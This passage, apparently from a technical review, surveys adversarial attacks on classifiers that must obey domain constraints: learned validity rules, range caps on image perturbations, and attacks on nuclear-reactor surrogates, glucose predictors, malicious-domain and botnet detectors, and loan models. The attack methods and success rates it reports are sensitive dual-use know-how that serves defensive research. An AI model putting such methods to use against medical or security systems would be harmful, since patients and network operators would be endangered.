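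*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) points out that soundness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone. Rejecting every input is sound because no invalid input gets through, and having no rules is complete because no valid input is rejected. A defender who wants both has to know exactly which inputs are valid.

Even then, some attacks would pass, because a valid input can be false. A glucose reading of 250 mg/dL is valid for someone with diabetes, even if that person's actual level is different.

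### Learning rules by elimination

Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules for network traffic and phishing websites with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. The algorithm starts with every rule that a chosen format can express, then goes through the genuine records and deletes any rule that a record breaks. It needs no examples of invalid inputs, which datasets rarely contain.

In their example, each network flow has a protocol (TCP or UDP) and a service (SSH for remote login, DNS for address lookup, or NTP for clock setting). SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either. Each candidate rule names one protocol and one or two services, and a flow satisfies the rule if it matches the protocol or any of the services. With two protocols and six possible sets of services, there are 12 candidates.

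The first record is SSH over TCP. It breaks three rules, which are "UDP, or DNS", "UDP, or NTP" and "UDP, or DNS or NTP", so the algorithm deletes them. DNS over TCP then removes two more, DNS over UDP three, and NTP over UDP another two. Two rules survive:

- The protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP. This rejects SSH over UDP.
- The protocol is UDP, or the service is SSH or DNS. This rejects NTP over TCP.

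Together the constraints accept the four valid combinations and reject the two invalid ones, so the set is sound and complete. This worked because the data contained every valid combination and no errors.

If the data had contained no DNS over TCP, two more rules would have survived, and both would reject DNS over TCP when it eventually appeared. Conversely, one corrupted record showing SSH over UDP would delete the only rule against that combination, and the system would then accept it from anyone.

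### Why the strictest rules memorise the data

The format of the rules matters as much as the data. In a second example from Sheatsley and colleagues, one feature is a letter from A to D and the other is a number from 1 to 4, which makes 16 possible combinations. Only A4, B4, C4 and D1 appear in the data. The rules the algorithm learns from them depend on how many values of each feature a rule may list.

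| Values listed per feature | Combinations accepted | Accepted but never seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | D2, D3, D4 |
| 2 | 5 | D4 |
| 3 | 4 | none |

When rules list one value per feature, the only one that survives is "the letter is D, or the number is 4". When they list three values per feature, each rule includes all the letters but one and all the numbers but one, so exactly one combination breaks it. There are 16 such rules, one for each combination, and each record eliminates only the rule it breaks. The 12 that remain reject every combination the algorithm has not seen, which amounts to storing a copy of the data.

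The four records don't show whether D4 is valid. If it is, the strictest set is incomplete, and if it isn't, the two looser sets are unsound. Any learning method faces the same problem, which only more data or outside knowledge can resolve.

With memorised rules, an attacker would have to submit an exact copy of a training record, but so would genuine users. For their experiments, Sheatsley and colleagues chose the loosest format, with one value per feature, to test the worst case, where the attacker has the most freedom. However, this format can miss real rules. In the protocol example, the four records eliminate every rule in this format, so the learned set would accept SSH over UDP.

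Even these loose rules rejected some real data. Rules learned only from the training records rejected 1.7% of the test records for network traffic and 0.45% for websites. The test records include network attacks and phishing pages, so these figures aren't pure false alarm rates for ordinary use.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) measured the trade-off on a bank's marketing records. They estimated completeness as the share of unseen genuine records that a rule set accepted. For soundness, they altered accepted records to break one of four hand-written rules and counted how many the learned rules then rejected. They compared Valiant's method with denial constraints, which forbid certain combinations of differences and similarities between two records. Up to 1% of the training data may break each constraint, so that one malformed or unusual record does not eliminate a useful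 rule.

| Rule set | Number of rules | Genuine records accepted | Altered records rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valiant's method, loosest format | 51,000 | 99.1% | 7.9% |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| Denial constraints, medium set | 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The medium set had the best balance by the paper's measure, but it still rejected more than one genuine record in nine. The large set's perfect score covers only violations of the four hand-written rules, so it doesn't prove the set is sound in general. Hand-written rules can also be incomplete, and one of these four, that students are single and no older than 35, was false for 0.2% of the records.

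### How false alarms add up

Range limits that each exclude very few genuine values can together reject many more genuine inputs. Suppose a model has 50 features and each range excludes 0.1% of genuine values. If the violations are independent, a genuine input passes every check with probability 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, and the system rejects the other 4.9%. If the same few inputs break all 50 ranges, it rejects only 0.1%. It can reject at most 5%, which happens when no input breaks more than one range.

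Real data usually fall between these cases. A very ill patient may have several extreme values at once, so fewer genuine inputs are rejected in total. If violations are independent, the share of genuine inputs rejected grows as follows.

| Each range excludes | 10 features | 50 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% |

Limits at the 99th percentile would reject about 40% of genuine inputs to a model with 50 independent features. To reject only 0.1% of genuine inputs, the designer could let each range exclude only one genuine value in 50,000. Setting such ranges from observed minima and maxima would take about 100,000 records.

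A system that receives an input every five minutes handles 288 a day. At a false alarm rate of 4.9%, it would reject about 14 genuine inputs a day, compared with about two a week at 0.1%. Attacks are usually much rarer than false alarms. If one input in 10,000 were an attack and the checks caught all of them, a 4.9% rate would produce about 490 false alarms for every attack caught.

### False alarms in recent tests

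Automatically generated checks can do much worse than these examples. Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026), in *PrismaDV*, used 63 valid datasets and 63 faulty ones to test tools that infer checks from a sample of data. Amazon's Deequ rejected 19 of the valid datasets and missed 36 of the faulty ones. TensorFlow Data Validation rejected 31 and missed 31. PrismaDV, which also reads the program that will use the data, rejected 2 and missed 15 in its best configuration.

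These counts are for whole datasets, and the benchmark was designed to include faults that are hard to recognise without reading the program, so the counts are poor estimates of how often a range check would reject a single reading. They do show that a tool with limits in the wrong places can be both too strict and too lenient.

Studies also count different things as false alarms. In a second test by Chen and colleagues, Deequ rejected 693 of 827 batches that the program could have handled safely. The researchers had added errors to all of those batches, so Deequ was often detecting real errors that didn't matter to the program. In *Automated Quality Check of Sensor Data Annotations*, manual review dismissed 3–4% of the errors reported for some types of issue. That figure is a share of the alarms, so it doesn't show what share of correct labels the software flagged.

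Saini and colleagues report a much higher false positive rate for an anomaly detector, about 48%, which fell to about 10% once they had filled in missing values. The 48% figure is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of 30 test records, which has the same average scores. In that breakdown, the detector recognised all 14 normal records, which would make the false positive rate zero.

### Rare values, drift and rejected inputs

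Genuine inputs that fail a tight check are often unusual. Liu requires pregnant patients to be between 15 and 50, which excludes a pregnant 14-year-old. Chen and colleagues describe a fictional travel company whose automatic check quarantines a night's bookings partly because of an unfamiliar guest category. The category is rare but valid, and engineers have to investigate before releasing the data.

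Normal data also change over time, which Sheatsley and colleagues discuss as concept drift. They suggest watching how often inputs break the learned rules, since a rising rate may mean that normal traffic has changed. Elimination makes it easy to remove an outdated rule, because it deletes any rule that a new record breaks. Restoring a rule is harder. If a service stops supporting a protocol, a rule excluding that protocol should now apply, but the old records still break it. The defender must either relearn all the rules or keep a log of which record caused each deletion. Automatic updating is also risky, because a single falsified record in the training data causes elimination to delete every rule the record breaks.

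How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what the system does next. At BlackRock, a serious breach can halt the process until staff resolve it or sign it off as a false alarm, while a minor one only produces a warning. Halting is safer against bad data, but each false alarm then delays the process and takes up staff time. Chen and colleagues warn that overly strict tests lead to alert fatigue, and staff who routinely sign off false alarms could sign off an attack too.

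Researchers working with stored data can analyze it both with and without implausible values. *Short-Term Effects of Spironolactone/Hydrochlorothiazide on Respiratory Support in Preterm Infants* kept implausible laboratory values in its main analysis and repeated the analysis without them. A model in live use, however, must handle each input as it arrives. The guide to health records recommends treating an impossible combination as missing and estimating the value from the patient's other data. A program can apply this rule consistently, but an attacker who can alter the other data can then influence the estimate.

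Automatic correction can be worse than rejection when the rule is incomplete. A rule in Liu says that people with diabetes must have raised glucose, and in one example the program changes a reading of 80 mg/dL to 140. The explanation mentions a patient without medication, but the rule does not include that condition. In an app that recommends insulin, the same correction would turn a genuine normal reading into a falsely high one, which is what the attacker in the glucose studies was trying to achieve.

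## How often do attacks succeed when every value must stay in range?

Tight limits make a system reject more genuine inputs, so a defender needs to know how many attacks the limits stop. In experiments so far, attackers who search within the limits from the start often succeed nearly as much as they would without them.

The most detailed measurements come from images. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues set a fixed limit on how much attackers could change an image in total, then restricted how much of that change could go into any one pixel value.

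### A fixed budget with a cap on each value

The study uses small pictures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and larger photographs from ImageNet. Each small picture has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change them by a total (ℓ1) of 4, or 20 for ImageNet. Each attack ran once without a cap on the change to each value, and again with caps of 64/255, 32/255 and so on down to 2/255. The smallest step an ordinary image file can store is 1/255.

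Such a cap is not quite a range check, because it limits the distance from the original image. Defenders never see the original, so they couldn't enforce the cap on incoming images. But it works like a check whose limits lie close to every genuine value, which is stricter than most fixed ranges.

The three attacks all use the model's gradients:

- ℓ1-APGD looks for the highest loss within the budget.
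- SLIDE also works within the budget but changes only a small share of the values at each step.
- FMN-L1 looks for the smallest change that works, which counts as a success if it fits the budget.

The researchers tested three attacks on two ordinary classifiers for each image collection, for a total of 18 settings. For each setting, they found the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success. This cap was 32/255 or lower in every setting. At these caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success, while the largest change to any single value fell by a median of 80%.

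The 97% is less impressive than it sounds, because the selection rule guarantees at least 95%. The minimum size of the caps is more informative.

| Tightest cap that kept 95% of success | Settings |
|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 |
| 4/255 | 2 |
| 8/255 | 7 |
| 16/255 | 4 |
| 32/255 | 3 |

On ImageNet, for example, ℓ1-APGD fooled the classifier ResNet-50 on 89.0% of images without a cap and on 85.0% with a cap of 4/255. If attackers had to keep 99% of their success instead of 95%, the median cap would rise from 8/255 to 32/255.

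### How attackers spread the change

Without a cap on how much each value can change, an attacker could in principle make a total change of 4 using only four pixel values. A cap of 8/255 forces the attacker to spread the same total over at least 128 values, and a cap of 2/255 over at least 510, which is still only a sixth of the values in a small picture. The attacker can therefore still make the whole change, and the only loss is that some of it goes to less influential values. In ordinary classifiers, many values seem to be nearly as useful to the attacker as the best ones.

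Shirian and colleagues measure how widely an attack spreads its changes by dividing the square of the total change by the sum of the squared changes. If an attack changes n values equally, the result is n. For the glucose change of (0, 0, 30, 40) in the first section, this gives 70² / 50² = 1.96. At the selected caps, this effective number of changed values nearly tripled.

A capped attack might also look less concentrated only because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, the researchers reran the uncapped attack on each image where the capped attack had succeeded, using exactly the same total change. For ℓ1-APGD on ResNet-50, the capped attack still spread that total over more values. The median effective number was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it.

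In 10 of the 18 settings, attackers with half the budget needed a looser cap to keep 95% of their success. In the other eight, they needed the same cap. A likely reason is that attackers with more budget than they need can use some of it on less useful values.

Spreading the change may also make it harder to see. With ℓ1-APGD on ResNet-50, the 4/255 cap reduced LPIPS, a computed estimate of how different two images look, by 68%. Nobody tested whether people notice the difference, but a limit on each value could plausibly make attacks less visible while barely reducing how often they succeed.

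### What clipping afterwards loses

An attacker who ignores the cap and clips the result at the end does far worse than one who accounts for the cap throughout. The researchers compared the two approaches on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images with a cap of 16/255.

| Attack | Success with post-hoc clipping | Success when searching within the cap |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-APGD | 46.7% | 92.2% |
| FMN-L1 | 3.8% | 91.9% |

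The gap is 45 percentage points for ℓ1-APGD and 88 for FMN-L1. It is probably larger for FMN-L1 because that attack searches for a change that barely causes a misclassification, so removing almost any part of the change restores the correct answer. ℓ1-APGD maximizes the loss, so its changes often go further than a misclassification requires.

Without the cap, FMN-L1 succeeded on 96% of these images. An attacker who respected the cap from the start would still succeed on 92%, but a tester who only clipped FMN-L1's results would wrongly conclude that the cap had stopped nearly every attack.

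### Why measured success can rise under a tighter cap

The true risk is the share of images for which some permitted change fools the model. A tighter cap cannot raise this share, but it can raise the measured success rate, because attack programs miss some of the changes that would work.

In the ViT-B/16 case described earlier, the measured success rate of ℓ1-APGD was 63.5% without a cap, 67.25% with a cap of 4/255, and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. By the study's measure, the attack therefore kept 106% of its uncapped success at 4/255. But an attacker without a cap could use every adversarial example found under the 32/255 cap, so the proper baseline is at least 78.75%, and the attack at 4/255 kept 85% of that.

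Shirian and colleagues attribute such reversals to the search, which takes a different path when the limits change. One possible reason is that an uncapped attack moves a few values so far that its initial gradient is no longer reliable.

A better baseline counts an image as vulnerable without the cap if either search succeeds. In the study's test on 700 ImageNet images, using ResNet-50, a cap of 64/255 and the best of five runs, both searches succeeded on 643 images, only the capped one on 18, only the uncapped one on 4, and neither on 35. Combining the searches gives 665 vulnerable images without the cap and 661 with it, so the cap reduces the attacker's measured successes by 0.6%. Comparing the searches separately makes the cap appear to raise the success rate from 92.4% to 94.4%.

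The comparison in the six SLIDE settings changes the projection as well as the cap. Without a cap, SLIDE used its original projection, which can waste part of the budget, while the capped version used the exact projection. The results may therefore understate how much the cap hinders the attacker.

The main result did not change in the tests where the researchers gave attacks more computing time. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, ℓ1-APGD with five restarts kept 95.8% of its uncapped success, and FMN-L1 with five times as many steps kept 96.3%.

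### Models trained to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers train a model on adversarial examples so that it learns to classify them correctly. Shirian and colleagues ran ℓ1-APGD and SLIDE against four models trained this way, and the tightest cap that kept 95% of the attacks' success varied much more.

| Changes the model was trained to resist | Images | ℓ1-APGD | SLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
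| ℓ1 | CIFAR-10 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 64/255 | 64/255 |
| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | none | 64/255 |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | none | 4/255 |

"None" means that the attack lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This makes sense for models trained against ℓ∞ changes, because they learn to withstand small changes to every value, and a cap pushes the attacker towards such changes. However, SLIDE kept all its success under a cap of 4/255 on the ImageNet model, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

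The attacks also succeed much less often to begin with. Against the model trained on ℓ1 changes, ℓ1-APGD succeeded on only 8.65% of images without a cap and 8.35% with a cap of 32/255. Limits may reduce the success rate by a larger proportion when the model is already hard to fool, but the rate has fewer percentage points to lose.

An attack can also have low success because it uses its budget in the wrong places. Shirian and Vadaei tested this in *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) on ten combinations of images and adversarially trained models. They used a much larger budget, an average change of 4/255 per value, with caps of around 12/255 that varied from pixel to pixel. An attacker has to change more than a quarter of the values to use the whole budget.

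Their method uses the gradient at the original image to estimate which locations most affect the model's score for the right answer. It then steers the search toward putting more change there and less elsewhere, within the same limits. Its success rate was 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points higher than that of the best of three comparison attacks. Those attacks put about 11% of their change into the most influential tenth of the image, close to the 10% an even spread would put there, while the new method put in 19% to 30%. It was still weaker than a version of ℓ1-APGD adapted to the same kind of limits, so even the improved rates understate what an attacker could do.

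### A nuclear surrogate attacked within its operating envelope

A defender can check sensor readings against their physical limits. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) attacked four neural networks used as surrogates, which are fast models that replace a slow simulation. The networks modeled a type of heat exchanger studied for advanced nuclear reactors, and the experiment used only simulated data.

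Each network receives 102 inputs: the speed and temperature of the incoming fluid, and the heat flux (heat per unit area) at 100 points along the wall. It predicts pressure and three velocity components at 3,977 points. On unaltered inputs, the networks' error was about 1.3–1.5%.

The attacker can replace 1, 3, 5 or 10 inputs, which is an ℓ0 limit on the perturbation. The attacker knows the sensor types and operating ranges and can query the network freely, but has no access to its parameters. The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of trial changes, combines them and retains those that increase the error. It is limited to roughly 6,000 queries when changing one input and 60,000 when changing ten. The search takes between 30 seconds and five minutes on a fast graphics processor.

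Every replaced value had to stay within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data.

| Input | Range open to the attacker | Operating envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet velocity (m/s) | 4.25–4.77 | 4.0–5.0 |
| Inlet temperature (K) | 275.4–309.4 | 263–323 |
| Wall heat flux (W/m²) | 6,285–18,891 | 0–20,000 |

A check that accepted only inlet velocities from 4.25 to 4.77 m/s would be too strict to use, because it would reject almost half the genuine values, which the simulations drew evenly from 4.0 to 5.0 m/s. Any practical range check on individual inputs would therefore accept all the attacker's values.

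An attack counted as a success if it changed the prediction by more than 30%, measured as the ℓ2 norm of the change relative to the original prediction. The table gives the success rate over 310 test cases and the largest error found for each network.

| Network | 1 input | 3 inputs | 5 inputs | 10 inputs | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
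| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |

Random changes within the same limits did much worse. With 50 random tries per test case, the success rate never exceeded 8.7%, so ordinary sensor noise is unlikely to reveal the weakness.

With identical limits and three altered inputs, attack success ranged from 13.1% to 94.5% depending on the network's design. POD-DeepONet builds each predicted field from 32 fixed patterns, which restricts how wrong the prediction can be. S-DeepONet processes the heat flux values in sequence, and the last few strongly affect the whole prediction.

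The high success rates against S-DeepONet depend on there being no checks beyond the input ranges. Roy and colleagues also tested whether the networks' outputs stayed within three standard deviations of normal outputs. Every successful one-input attack passed this check, but no S-DeepONet attack that altered three or more inputs did. The check would have stopped the attacks that produced the 94.5% success rate, but not those that produced the 17.1% rate. These attacks weren't designed to pass the output check, though, and it might stop fewer attacks that were.

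The altered heat flux profiles also look unnatural, even though each value is within the operating envelope. In the simulations, the flux follows half a sine wave, rising smoothly from zero and falling back to zero. Attacks on S-DeepONet often changed the last few points, where a genuine value would be below 2,000 W/m² but the attacker's lowest permitted replacement was 6,285 W/m². This creates a spike that the sine formula could never produce. A range check with separate limits for each point on the wall would reject it.

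It is also unclear how much of the error comes from flaws in the networks. Roy and colleagues compare the attacked prediction with the original one, not with a simulation of the altered conditions. If the inlet velocity really changed, the flow would change too, and an accurate surrogate should predict that. Roy and colleagues also prove that, as a surrogate becomes more accurate, its response to a small false input approaches that of the real system. Some of the 30% may therefore be a correct prediction for conditions that don't exist. Such a prediction would still mislead an operator, and making the network more accurate would not prevent that.

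### Glucose readings within physiological limits

The 2024 attack on glucose predictions raises the same issue, since the false readings are values that a patient could have. Elnawawy and colleagues used data from six patients, with about 10,000 training records and 2,500 test records per patient. They attacked bidirectional LSTMs, neural networks that read a series of measurements both forwards and backwards. They used one model for each patient and one trained on all six.

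The attacker could read the app's other data but alter only the glucose readings, and did not know the model's structure or training data. The attack toolkit URET searched for sequences of permitted changes that would make the model predict high glucose. False readings had to lie between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The study states no other limit on the size of a change, so a reading could move anywhere within those ranges.

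The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose and reflect the attacker's goal. A real range check would also have to accept normal and low readings, so it would give an attacker more options than these limits did.

| True level | Situation | Success, most resistant patient | Success, most vulnerable patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
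| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

Before the attack, the models' root mean square error was about 18.3 mg/dL. The attack raised it in every model, and raised it more with the after-meal limits, even though fewer of those attacks succeeded. With those limits, false readings of at least 180 push the prediction further from the truth, but the prediction also has to exceed 180 instead of 125 to count as high.

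The table doesn't isolate the effect of tighter limits. Attacks succeeded less often with the range 180–499 than with the wider range 125–499, but the attacker's target also changed, and either change could explain the drop.

In 2025, Elnawawy and colleagues repeated the attack on six more patients and again found large differences between patients. The patients who were hardest to attack tended to have a higher ratio of normal to abnormal readings in their records. All the patients had the same limits, so the limits cannot explain the differences.

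Any success within these limits proves that the range check alone doesn't protect the patient. But neither the glucose study nor the surrogate study ran the same attack without limits, so we can't tell from them how much harder the check makes the attack. For the patient with 28.0% success on low readings after a meal, the limits could have stopped anywhere from none of the attacks, if an unlimited attacker would also have succeeded 28% of the time, to 72% of them, if an unlimited attacker would always have succeeded. Roy and colleagues expect that allowing two or three standard deviations instead of one would raise success against the surrogates, but they didn't test this.

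## How much harder are attacks when features must also agree with one another?

Unlike range checks, rules that relate features to one another prevent an attacker from choosing each value separately. In most experiments so far, such rules stopped nearly every attack designed without them in mind. Attacks that took the rules into account did far better, and some succeeded on every input. Even so, in one test, stricter rules cut the success rate of a rule-aware attack from about 78% to about 30%.

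### Why one change forces another

Chernikova and Oprea (*FENCE*, 2019) studied a model that uses a company's web traffic to decide whether an internet domain is malicious. Its 89 features include the number of computers that contacted the domain, the total number of connections and the average per computer. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, which treats every feature as independent, on a domain that only one computer had contacted. The attack raised the total from 15 connections to 233.56 and the average from 15 to 59.94. With only one computer, the average must equal the total, so these values are impossible together, though each could pass a range check.

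A rule can involve more features than that. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, use loan applications in which the monthly instalment I depends on the amount L, the interest rate R and the number of months T:

I = L × R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332 a month over 36 months and $222 a month over 60. An attacker who lowers only the instalment, from $332 to $222, breaks the rule that it must match the loan's amount, rate and term. Extending the term to 60 months makes the record consistent again. But the term is also an input to the model, and if the model scores longer loans as riskier, this change may undo the attack.

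Equations like this must hold exactly. A small step in any direction from a point well inside the range limits stays within them, but almost any step that changes the four loan features independently breaks the formula.

Categorical features also leave gaps between valid inputs. If the lender offers only 36 and 60 months, just two instalments are possible for a given amount and rate, and no series of small valid steps leads from one to the other. In early experiments for their 2021 study, Sheatsley and colleagues kept every intermediate input valid and found that the rules sometimes confined the attack to small regions around the original, which they compare to archipelagos.

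Repairing an invalid input is also harder. Projecting onto a box requires finding at most one number, λ, shared by all the features. With logical rules, correcting one feature can break a rule about another, so a program may have to try different combinations of values and backtrack. Deciding whether any combination satisfies a set of logical rules is NP-complete in general, although modern solvers handle many practical cases.

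### Two studies with opposite conclusions

Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains*, concluded that constraints did not appear to make models robust, but a year later Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that they did. Both studies gave the attacker full access to the model and used NSL-KDD, a collection of network traffic records covering benign traffic and four kinds of attack.

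| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | NSL-KDD (41 features), UNSW-NB15 network traffic (48) | NSL-KDD (11 features), phishing websites (10) |
| Rules | which features can occur with which protocol | 5,330 learned rules for NSL-KDD, 1,995 for phishing |
| Attack | changes as few features as possible | PGD changes many features slightly; CSP changes one at a time |
| When the rules apply | during the attack | after it, through a limited repair |
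| Attacker's goal | the label "benign" | any wrong label |
| Score | share of attempted inputs labelled benign | model accuracy, counting invalid inputs as correctly classified |

The 2020 attack repeatedly changes the feature with the most influence on the model's output, then corrects any conflict with the protocol. Suppose the most useful change to a UDP flow is to switch its service to FTP, which runs only over TCP. The attack also switches the protocol to TCP, sets to zero every feature that TCP doesn't allow, and restricts later changes to features that TCP does allow.

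This attack succeeded on more than 95% of inputs, about as often as on images. In one run on NSL-KDD, it changed an average of 4.2 of the model's 123 inputs. The dataset has only 41 features, but each category gets its own input column. Changing the same three features in every record sometimes fooled the models on more than 80% of the test data.

In the experiment with five random features, the researchers chose 317 malicious records that the model classified correctly and with the most confidence. They let the attacker change only a random set of features, and tested up to 1,500 sets of each size. The success rate began to fall when the attacker controlled only about 12 features, and with five it was just under 50%. That rate is an average over random sets, so an attacker who controls five influential features could do much better.

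The 2021 study ran PGD without regard to the rules, and up to 82% of the resulting inputs broke at least one. A solver then tried to repair each invalid input by changing at most 20% of its features (two out of ten). Enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy on the phishing data by up to 34%.

### Rules, budgets and scoring

The rules differed in how much freedom they left attackers. The 2020 rules only linked other features to the protocol. TCP allowed 112 of the encoded features and UDP allowed 27, so an attacker with a UDP flow could switch to TCP to gain more options. Each of the 2021 rules covered all the features at once.

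The 2021 study also kept each value within the range seen for the input's true class, so that a denial-of-service attack, for example, kept a typical packet rate. The 2020 attack had no such limit, so it could turn a malicious UDP flow into a valid FTP connection that might no longer do what the attacker needed. Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that they could not easily check whether it still did, and they ran the experiment with random features partly to avoid this problem.

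Neither study tested its attack under the other's rules, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. The effect of the budget is easier to see, because the 2021 study compared two attacks under the same rules. After ten steps, PGD broke the rules in nearly 60% of cases. CSP, which changes the most influential feature at each step, broke them in at most 10%, and the solver could repair nearly all of those cases. An original record obeys every rule, so an attack that changes only a few features has fewer chances to break one.

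The scoring also matters because it could account for the whole 34% gain on the phishing data. The solver failed to repair about 40% of PGD's inputs, and each of these counted as correctly classified, which guarantees about 40% accuracy however the model classifies the rest. Counting a rejected input as a failed attack is fair, but the gain then shows how poorly PGD with a small repair satisfies the rules. A better attack might lose much less of its success.

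### FENCE changes dependent features together

Chernikova and Oprea tested directly whether it matters when the attacker deals with the rules. Their attack, FENCE, groups features that depend on one another into families. Each family has a representative, such as the total number of connections, from which the program can update the others. The attack then repeats these steps:

1. Compute the gradient and select the changeable feature with the largest value.
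2. If that feature belongs to no family, change it as an ordinary gradient attack would.
3. If it belongs to a family, change the representative and then update the other members to match.
4. If a change to a family exceeds the budget, halve the step and try again.

When FENCE changes a feature, it also updates the features that depend on it. For example, if three computers made 15 connections, the average is 5 per computer. When FENCE raises the total to 21, it also sets the average to 7. Other update functions keep a ratio within limits, adjust a minimum or maximum, or make sure that exactly one category is selected. The attack stops when the model gives the label the attacker wants or the attack reaches its step limit.

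The researchers attacked 412 malicious domains with an ℓ2 budget of 20, changing only the 31 features they considered changeable.

| Attack | Treatment of the rules | Success |
|---|---|---|
| FENCE, main version | enforced at every step | 98.3% |
| FENCE, features chosen at random | enforced at every step | 91.7% |
| FENCE, with an objective like Carlini and Wagner's | enforced at every step | 79% |
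| Carlini and Wagner | ignored | 98%, but the inputs are invalid |
| Carlini and Wagner, then repair | enforced afterwards | 2 of 412 inputs |

Repairing the inputs afterwards made the attack ineffective, even though the repair used the same update functions as FENCE. The objective explains only part of the difference, because FENCE still reached 79% with a similar objective. Choosing features at random reduced the attack's success by less than 7 percentage points, so on this model, keeping each family of features consistent mattered far more than picking the best feature.

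A second test used botnet traffic, with 756 features that summarise connections on 17 groups of ports. The attacker could only add traffic, which left the existing malicious activity intact. FENCE reached 99% success at an ℓ2 distance of 16. At distances above 10, it added at most 12 connections, which is trivial for someone who already controls a computer on the network.

Some of FENCE's other changes would be much harder to make. In one example, it raised a domain's registration age from 349 to 3,616. If the unit is days, the attacker would have to wait almost nine years. A defender could therefore gain more from using features that are hard to falsify than from adding rules about features that are easy to falsify.

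Someone must also define FENCE's feature families and write the update functions. This is easy when the constraint is an average but harder when many rules overlap.

### C-PGD turns rules into penalties

Simonetto and colleagues wanted an attack that needs only a list of rules. Their first method, C-PGD, turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when an input obeys the rule and grows with the size of the violation.

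| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | a − b if this is positive, otherwise 0 |
| a = b | the absolute difference between a and b |
| rule 1 and rule 2 | the sum of their penalties |
| rule 1 or rule 2 | the smaller of their penalties |

The attack then uses gradient steps to maximise

loss(x + δ) − sum of all penalties.

Suppose a hostname cannot be longer than the URL that contains it, and an altered record gives 30 characters for the hostname and 25 for the URL, for a penalty of 5. Making the hostname one character longer adds 1 to the penalty. If this raises the loss by only 0.4, the loss minus the penalty falls, and the attack reverses the change. If it raises the loss by 1.5, the attack keeps lengthening the hostname, because a penalty discourages violations without forbidding them. C-PGD also applies a repair step for rules whose penalties don't suit gradient methods.

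The penalties can also conflict. The botnet data have 360 relational rules, and the gradients of their penalties may point in different or even opposite directions. C-PGD found no valid adversarial examples on this dataset.

### MOEVA searches without gradients

The same study introduced MOEVA, which uses an evolutionary search and needs only the model's output scores. It starts with many copies of the original record, which is valid by construction. In each generation, it mixes values from pairs of records and makes random changes, while respecting each feature's range and leaving fixed features alone. It then scores every record on three measures:

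- how strongly the model still favours the correct class
- the distance from the original
- the total penalty for broken rules

MOEVA compares records on the three measures separately and prefers those that no other record beats, meaning that no other record is at least as good on all three and better on at least one. A record that fools the model but breaks a rule can therefore survive alongside one that obeys every rule but doesn't yet fool the model, and the search can combine them in later generations.

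The researchers attacked neural networks with 4,000 rejected loan applications and 389 botnet records. They also tried PGD followed by a solver that searched for a valid input nearby.

| Data | Attack | Obeys the rules | Fools the model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | PGD | 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| Loans | PGD, then solver | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Loans | C-PGD | 61.7% | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Loans | MOEVA | 100% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
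| Botnet | PGD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Botnet | PGD, then solver | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Botnet | C-PGD | 0% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Botnet | MOEVA | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the botnet data, the solver repaired every input, but none of them fooled the model. This agrees with the result from FENCE. Yet MOEVA succeeded every time, so the rules themselves did not protect the model.

On the loan data, as with the capped image attacks, the stronger search is the right baseline for measuring the effect of the rules. MOEVA fooled the model on 97.5% of applications while obeying the rules, so they lowered its success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points. PGD fooled the model on only 22.2% of applications, even without the rules.

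The rules made more difference for some random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often MOEVA fooled these forests when invalid inputs counted as successes and when they didn't.

| Data | Invalid inputs counted | Only valid inputs counted |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 61.8% | 41.5% |
| Botnet | 7.6% | 5.4% |
| Malware | 100% | 39.3% |
| Phishing URLs | 32.1% | 31.9% |

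The success rate fell by 61 percentage points on the malware data, which have only seven relational rules but also 88 features that the attacker cannot change. It hardly changed on the phishing URLs, which have 14 relational rules. The number of rules is therefore a poor guide to how much they hinder an attacker. The figures in the first column may be too low, though, because MOEVA's search was designed to satisfy the rules throughout, and a search without them might have fooled the models more often.

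### Adding rules on purpose

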